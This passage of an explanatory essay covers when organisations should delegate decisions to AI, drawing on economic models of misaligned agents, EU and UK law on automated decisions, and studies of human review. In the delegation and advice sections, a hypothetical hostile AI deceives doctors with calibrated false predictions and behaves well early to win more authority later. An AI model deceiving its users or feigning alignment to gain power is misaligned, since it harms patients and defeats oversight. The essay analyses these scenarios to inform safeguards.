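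What matters is how far a group's success rate is from 50%, the point at which treating everybody and treating nobody are equally good. Suppose the hospital restricts the data so tightly that a hostile AI can do hardly any worse than choose at random. In a group with a success rate $p$ below 50%, each random treatment loses $1-2p$ on average, while a helpful AI can still gain 1 from each person it chooses. Some delegation therefore makes sense if

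$$1-\eta > \eta\,(1-2p)$$

A random treatment loses 0.04 in a group with a 48% success rate, but 0.8 in a group with a 10% success rate, so the hospital risks much less by letting the AI choose in the first group.

Real organisations often start with low-risk cases instead. The Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, dropped the second reader only where cancer was unlikely. That saved radiologists' time, a benefit Fudenberg and Liang's model doesn't include. Their model also has no skilled human who examines each case. They treat delegation to a human as equivalent to giving the AI no extra data, so the only alternative to the AI is a blanket rule based on group success rates. A hospital with good doctors has a better alternative, and so less reason to delegate than the model implies.

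The blanket rules also raise a fairness problem. With a weight of 60% on the worst case, the hospital would let the AI decide which younger patients to treat but refuse treatment to everyone over 75, including the one in ten who would benefit. A woman of 80 could reasonably object that she was denied an individual assessment because of her age. In the model, her missed treatment has a value of 0, the same as withholding a treatment that would have made someone worse off.

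### Testing the assumptions

Few misaligned systems would try to do as much damage as possible. A hospital's AI might favour patients whose treatment earns the most money. With the restricted data, its result would fall between −15 and +25, because those are the limits for any AI, whatever its aims. Assuming that the AI is either wholly helpful or wholly hostile is therefore a sound way to find the limits. But it may be too cautious for deciding whether to delegate, since a system with slightly different aims could be very useful.

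Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study partial misalignment. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. She can also let Bob decide whether to open it, after he learns one value that is not in the box. If Bob wanted exactly what she wants, she would get 2.33 on average by delegating. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal probability. With that bias, she would get only 1.92 on average by delegating, so she should decide for herself. If the bias were less than 1 in either direction, it would not change any of Bob's decisions, and she should delegate.

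Herrmann and colleagues conclude that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, while trusting it with one kind of decision can make sense even if it is significantly misaligned. They also point out that a capable agent may have options a person would never have, which can make the results much better or much worse. Fudenberg and Liang's AI has only two options for each patient, so the hospital can calculate its worst case, which would be harder to do for an AI agent with an email account and a bank card.

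The one-for-one trade between gain and loss depends on counting benefit and harm equally. If harm counts three times as much, the outcome of letting the AI choose 40 people from unrestricted data can range from +40 to −120. The success rate above which treatment's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm also rises from 50% to 75%. Fudenberg and Liang note that the hospital should then rank groups by their distance from this threshold, which in their example would put patients aged 40–75 ahead of the youngest group.

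The hospital must also know its success rates. If only 30 people in the group would benefit, but the hospital believes that 40 would and has the AI choose 25 from the restricted data, the best case falls from +25 to +5 while the worst case stays at −15. Hospitals may well get these rates wrong because they have results only for the patients they treated, a problem known as selective labels.

Finally, the model covers a single decision, so nobody learns from the results. In practice the hospital might learn quickly, because all 25 of a helpful AI's patients would benefit in the best case, compared with about 5 of a hostile AI's patients in the worst. Fudenberg and Liang suggest studying repeated decisions, in which early delegation would provide information about the AI's aims but risk harm. Herrmann and colleagues simulated repeated delegation and found that it moved towards the best choice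 of who should decide, but they warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A hostile AI that expected to gain more authority later could also start by choosing patients who would benefit.

Newer theories relax some of these assumptions. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), an AI's behaviour today affects what it may do tomorrow. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) allows for an AI that conceals its abilities as well as its aims.

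### Asking for advice instead of delegating

In the worst case, having the AI make predictions and letting doctors decide is worse than letting the AI decide, even though it may seem safer. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models this arrangement. Suppose the data perfectly separate the 100 patients into the 40 who would benefit from treatment and the 60 who wouldn't. A hostile AI can tell the doctors that the 40 have no chance of benefiting and that the other 60 each have a two-thirds chance. This agrees with everything the doctors know, because two-thirds of 60 is 40. They treat the 60, none of whom benefit, and the result is −60.

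The same lie would fail in a group where only 30 people would benefit. The AI would have to persuade the doctors that the other 70 had at least an even chance of benefiting. That would mean at least 35 people benefiting, and the doctors know the number is 30. In the group where 40 would benefit, the doctors could protect themselves by refusing to treat more than 40 people whatever the AI predicted, so the worst result would be −40. This limit protects patients here whether the AI decides or only advises.

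Economists compared delegation with advice long before they applied the comparison to AI. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed that a boss does better by delegating to a better-informed subordinate than by asking him for information, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the boss's uncertainty.

Suppose a project needs between €0 and €100,000, with every amount equally likely. An engineer knows the right amount but always wants €10,000 more. If he sets the budget, it will be €10,000 too high. If he only advises, he has a reason to exaggerate, so his boss can't trust an exact figure. In the standard model of such advice, he can credibly tell her only whether the project needs more or less than €30,000. She then sets a budget of €65,000 or €15,000, which is wrong by €14,500 on average, so she would do better to delegate. If he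 always wanted €30,000 more, she couldn't believe anything he said. She should then set the budget herself at €50,000, because it would be wrong by €25,000 on average, compared with €30,000 if she delegated.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A subordinate who expects a veto has a reason to propose what the boss will accept instead of what he knows to be best. But a hostile AI's conflict with its users is extreme, so this result doesn't count against keeping a veto over a system that may be hostile. The veto would still be useless if the person holding it couldn't recognise a bad choice.

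### When the human is the one with different aims

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, reverses the roles. An agency can either act on the predictions of an algorithm it trusts or pass them to a human who knows more about the case but has slightly different goals. Xu's example is a child protection service whose social workers may investigate too few reports because investigations take effort.

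Suppose the agency wants to investigate whenever the chance of maltreatment is above 50%, but a social worker does so only above 70%. The algorithm gives 100 reports a 60% chance each. The worker can tell from what she knows that 80 of them have a 65% chance and the other 20 a 40% chance. Neither figure reaches 70%, so she investigates none of them. If investigating a real case counts as +1 and a false alarm as −1, her decisions score 0, whereas the agency would have scored +20 by investigating all 100 itself, so keeping a human in the loop has made the decisions worse.

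The result changes if the worker can divide the reports into 50 with a 90% chance and 50 with a 30% chance. She then investigates only the first 50, which yields +40. Xu proves that delegation helps only when the human's information can change the decision and the agency, given the same information, would agree with whichever choice she made.

A more accurate prediction can also do harm. Suppose half of 1,000 reports are real, and the worker's own judgement is right 80% of the time. Without an algorithm, she investigates the 500 reports that worry her, of which 400 are real, for a payoff of +300. The agency then gives her a score that is right 65% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers.

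| | Reports that worry her | Real cases among them | Does she investigate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 295 | 260 (88%) | Yes | +225 |
| Low score | 205 | 140 (68%) | No | 0 |

She has more information than before, but the total falls from +300 to +225. The low score makes her drop 205 worrying reports that the agency would have wanted her to investigate. If the agency made the score slightly less informative, so that a low score meant a 37% chance of maltreatment instead of 35%, she would investigate those reports again and the total would return to +300. If the algorithm were right 95% of the time, the agency could act on it directly and the total would be +450.

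Like Fudenberg and Liang, Xu finds that restricting information in only one direction can be best, though in Xu's model the restriction is meant to influence a human. Xu assumes that the agency knows exactly how the worker's aims differ from its own, and that the worker combines the score with her own judgement perfectly. An agency that misjudged her aims could withhold useful information without any benefit, and a worker who discovered that the score was deliberately vague might stop trusting it.

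Xu suggests that such conflicts explain why people using an algorithm often do worse than the algorithm alone. The conflicts may be part of the reason, but the theory proves only that more information or human involvement can make decisions worse, not how often this happens. An agency could measure that for its own staff with a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

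## Legal rights to a human decision, and whether human review works

European law gives people a right to human involvement in decisions, whereas the economic models of delegation involve a human only where that improves the result. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of January 1978 that barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU extended the rule to other decisions in 1995. Since 2018 the rule has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

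### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the right as a ban, so an organisation that violates it breaks the law even if nobody complains.

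European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement has to be meaningful, "not a token review", because a company could otherwise easily escape the ban by paying someone to click "approve". According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, a person with real authority to decide must actually intervene, not just be able to. If a caseworker examines one file in ten and signs the rest, the system is arguably deciding the other nine.

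There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, and the CJEU has held that these include the same three rights. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

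The exceptions are broad. The GDPR's preamble says a law may authorize automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion, so a welfare agency could automate its fraud checks if parliament passed a suitable statute. Consent is also a weak protection for someone who urgently needs a loan when every lender asks for it.

Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, so its rights to contest the result and have a person review it do not apply either. An applicant rejected by a hurried but genuine reviewer may therefore have fewer rights under the article than one rejected by software alone.

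### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and delete some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

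In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that defence because the score met all three conditions of Article 22. First, the concept of a decision is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. Second, SCHUFA produced the score automatically. Third, the score significantly affected OQ, because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

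The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank would owe her an explanation but could not give one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score that led to the refusal.

The ruling brings the law closer to Aghion and Tirole's concept of real authority, since a score can count as the decision even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan. But this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose one bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores and 5% of those with high scores, while another refuses 40% and 30%. The same score would probably count as a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank but not to the second, even though SCHUFA did nothing different. The Court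 did not set a percentage for determining when a score counts as a decision.

Refusal rates alone can also mislead. The first bank might carefully examine every applicant's income and debts and still reach the same result as the score, because its review and the score measure the same thing. To find out whether the bank relies on the score, a regulator would have to compare applicants with similar finances but different scores. A similar comparison could test how far employers rely on Workday's grades.

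According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. Its judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of a score but not its calculation.

In February 2025, the CJEU clarified what an explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer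 gets to see.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). (The CNIL is the French regulator, which worked on the case with the Dutch one.)

Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. The regulator found that the software also permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber disputes this, saying that people reviewed every permanent removal. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That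 number excludes other years and temporary suspensions, which can cost a driver several days' income. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

A right to contest a decision helps only people who know they have it. According to Rijo, nearly two in five Dutch residents are unaware of this right. The Dutch authority has drafted guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful.

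### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who gets public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

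Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is unusual in a statute, but awareness does not eliminate the bias, and a developer could comply by adding a warning that users soon stop reading. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that entered into force on July 27. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed above and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices.

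The EU has so far not adopted a similar revision of Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several digital laws to cut firms' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). One change would have let a firm call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. By March 2026 a draft by the member states appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states announced their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A summary by the Society for Computers and Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, covers changes on research, data breaches and cookies, but none to Article 22. Talks will begin once the European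 Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the 2018 rule still applies.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on February 5, 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate significant decisions for most purposes, but they must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. A restriction close to the old ban still applies to decisions based on sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

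EU law lets employers use software to reject applicants without human involvement only if an exception applies, while British law generally allows it if the employer provides safeguards. Those safeguards depend on employers knowing when their software is making the decision. Many of the employers the ICO contacted apparently did not know, so some rejected applicants might never hear about their right to human review.

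The British rule relies on people checking decisions afterwards, which can be a better use of their time than checking every decision beforehand. In an invented example, software refuses 10,000 applications, 500 of them wrongly. Staff who spend two minutes on each refusal before it goes out need 333 hours and might catch 20% of the mistakes, or 100. If they instead review only contested refusals, and half of the wrongly refused applicants contest along with 250 others, the same 333 hours allow 40 minutes for each case. Staff who correct 80% of the mistakes they see would then correct 200.

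If two in five of the people wrongly refused don't know they can contest the decision, the number falls to 120. That is still more than 100, but those 120 people have had to wait for a loan, or for a job that may since have gone to someone else. Later review therefore suits decisions that an organisation can fully undo, and it depends on telling people clearly what has happened.

### Reasons for a human decision, and a reply

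One reason for wanting a human decision is dignity. A person may feel that someone who is about to change her life should at least have thought about her. *Justice by Algorithm* makes a precise version of this argument about criminal sentencing. It argues that condemning a crime is a valuable part of passing a sentence, and that using algorithms threatens that value, even if they only advise and are as capable as human judges. Making the algorithms more accurate wouldn't meet this objection. But the objection applies to little beyond punishment, because decisions such as calculating a tax refund don't involve condemning anyone.

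Another reason is the need for an explanation. *Algorithms and Autonomy* connects worries about transparency and fairness to personal autonomy, using cases such as teacher evaluation and background checks. A teacher who doesn't know why she got a bad rating can't improve or show that the rating is wrong. Ferreira describes a similar worry that people who use algorithms may lose some of their own agency if they follow recommendations they can't understand.

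A human can also hear facts that no form asks for. The parent of a child who had a seizure at check-in could have quickly told an official about it, but no airline database would have shown it.

The last reason is responsibility. Liu and Xu argue that if people give up control completely, it becomes unclear who should answer for the harm. They draw on two conditions for meaningful control set by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The mechanism that produces a decision must respond to the relevant reasons for and against it, and somebody must take responsibility for that mechanism. The conditions don't require a person to approve each decision, and a clerk who signs decisions without reading them meets neither. A department might meet both if it had tested its software, could change it and publicly answered for its results.

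In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that people may be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than with a right to a human one. A human official may sincerely give a reason that isn't the real one, whereas an investigator can test a program by changing one fact and running it again to see whether the result changes. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. An office with 50 prejudiced caseworkers has to retrain all of them, but it only has to fix a fault in a program once.

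A person who oversees a system in name only can even obscure who is responsible for its decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

The reply is convincing about explaining and contesting decisions if people can get the actual grounds for a decision and appeal to an official who can change it. A fault found in one case must also lead to a correction in all the others, because a consistent machine otherwise repeats the same mistake. Under Robodebt, a successful appeal did not lead to such a correction.

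### Which decisions people would hand over

Public opinion depends on whether the AI advises or decides. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022 for *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023). It found that 7% favoured letting AI make the final hiring decision and 71% opposed it. Letting AI review applications had more support, with 28% in favour and 41% opposed.

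In the same survey, 47% of respondents expected AI to be better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way, and only 15% expected it to be worse. Many must therefore have wanted a person to decide even though they thought AI would be more consistent.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute put a more abstract question to about 4,000 people in Britain in *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). Only 10% thought that making the most accurate decision was more important than explaining it, and 26% thought humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human.

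These surveys predate most people's experience with current AI, and answers about imaginary systems may not predict how someone would choose between an automated decision in two days and a human one in six months. The surveys also don't measure whether human review protects anyone, and people who feel safer with a human involved could be wrong about how much that human notices.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

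Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They struggle to judge how good a prediction is, and they override good advice as well as bad. He also argues that oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and the company that built the algorithm can blame that person when it fails.

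Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. One objection is that this would also delay good systems, while people continue to suffer from the existing staff's mistakes. The proposal is easier to defend if agencies must produce the same kind of evidence about their staff.

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that human review may get worse as systems get better, because operators become complacent when a machine is reliable. Their paper *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019) draws on decades of research into pilots and other operators. A talk of the same title and year explains that an operator is complacent when she assumes the system is infallible and stops actively monitoring it. Automation bias goes further, because the operator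 ignores other evidence, including her own senses.

The effect can cancel out an improvement. If a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and an alert reviewer catches 60, then 40 mistakes remain. The developer halves the system's errors to 50, but the reviewer now sees so few that she catches only 10, and 40 remain again. In general, if the error rate falls from $e_1$ to $e_2$ and the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from $c_1$ to $c_2$, people are better off only if

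$$e_2(1-c_2) < e_1(1-c_1)$$

If the system were wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, people would be better off even if the reviewer paid no attention. The danger comes from systems that are good enough for people to stop paying attention but not good enough to work alone. Zerilli and colleagues therefore recommend that, except in special circumstances, organisations should not use algorithms for high-stakes decisions unless the algorithms are significantly better than humans in the relevant area.

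However, people may not trust machines more than they trust other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments with about 2,850 people in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whatever its source. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this bias, possibly, the researchers suggest, because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

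### When people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall appeared in tasks that involved making a decision. Results were more promising when the task was to create something, such as a text.

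People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds could tell when to trust the AI, but people who were hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not, so they replaced some of its right answers with wrong ones.

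The effect of human review on accuracy also depends on how many of the system's outputs were already right. A reviewer might correct half of the wrong outputs but also make 4% of the right ones wrong.

| Per 1,000 cases | System wrong in 20% | System wrong in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 25 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 32 | 38 |
| Errors after review | 132 | 63 |

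The same reviewer prevents 68 errors with the weaker system and adds 13 with the better one. If $e$ is the system's error rate, $c$ the share of errors the reviewer corrects and $f$ the share of right outputs she spoils, review reduces errors only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f$$

This reviewer does more good than harm only if the system is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. As systems improve, even reviewers who never become complacent will therefore do harm unless they become more selective.

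The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed are now mostly out of date because they used older AI, and their participants were often volunteers with little at stake. Newer studies with professionals have also had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors had no training in using GPT-4, though, and a written case leaves out most of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient.

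In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a simple labelling task. Participants who had to supply the correct answer whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors. An agency that makes its staff justify every override in writing, but not every approval, is probably discouraging them from overriding the system when it is wrong.

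The minority of bail judges who improved on a risk score had relevant information that the software lacked, such as a defendant's mental health. So did the Swedish radiologists who read mammograms with AI support, for example when a woman had reported a lump. Both groups were also skilled at the task, and their decisions took effect. A reviewer has none of these advantages if they see the same record as the software, have two minutes to decide and need a manager's permission to disagree.

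Organisations can measure how often their reviewers catch wrong decisions. Airports test screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, and a welfare office could mix 100 wrong decisions into its reviewers' files and remove them before they took effect. If reviewers caught 20, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 13% and 29%. The test would somewhat overstate their usual rate, because the planted cases would make errors more common than normal, but it would still be far more informative than a written policy of involving a human. The same test could show whether managers in California who corroborate a dismissal, as the state's new law requires, would ever notice a wrong one.

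### What administrative law suggests

Governments have long delegated power to bodies that know more than their overseers and may pursue different aims. American administrative law governs such bodies, and Caputo proposes applying its lessons to AI. He focuses mainly on using AI to help govern AI, for example to decide when a company should test a model for dangerous abilities, but most of the lessons also apply to decisions about people.

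Under American law, Congress can delegate power only for a limited purpose and with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. It has to be especially explicit about questions of great importance. If Australia had applied such a rule to Robodebt, officials could not have started averaging incomes after a Cabinet submission that never explicitly mentioned averaging. Since 2024, American courts have stopped deferring to an agency's reading of the statute that gives it power. By analogy, an AI agent should not be the one to interpret the limits of its own authority.

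Judges often can't tell whether an expert agency has made the right decision about, say, air pollution, but they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its actual reasons, not excuses made up later. Caputo thinks people could oversee AI in the same way, and perhaps more thoroughly, because researchers can examine a model's internals and monitor its written reasoning. That is optimistic for current language models, whose written reasoning may not match what produced the answer. Checking reasons works better for simpler models like Amsterdam's, where anyone can add up how much each factor contributed to a score.

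American agencies must also usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. People affected by a rule often know things its designers don't. A student could have told the Australian government that few students earn the same amount every fortnight. This consultation happens before the system harms anyone, and one good comment can prevent thousands of wrong decisions, whereas a reviewer can correct only one case at a time.

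The comparison is limited because software, unlike an agency, has no officials who can lose their jobs and no budget from which a court can order compensation. The organisation that uses the software therefore has to provide the accountability and compensation. Caputo describes his analysis as preliminary and doesn't offer rules for deciding which powers to delegate.

One of the cases he cites, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), does provide a test for how much procedure a person is owed. A court weighs how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. The Supreme Court used this test to rule that officials could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without an oral hearing first, partly because such decisions rest mainly on written medical reports. Six years earlier, it had required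 a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on. The same test would favour a human decision before an automated system stops a family's only income, but only if the human is likely to catch mistakes.
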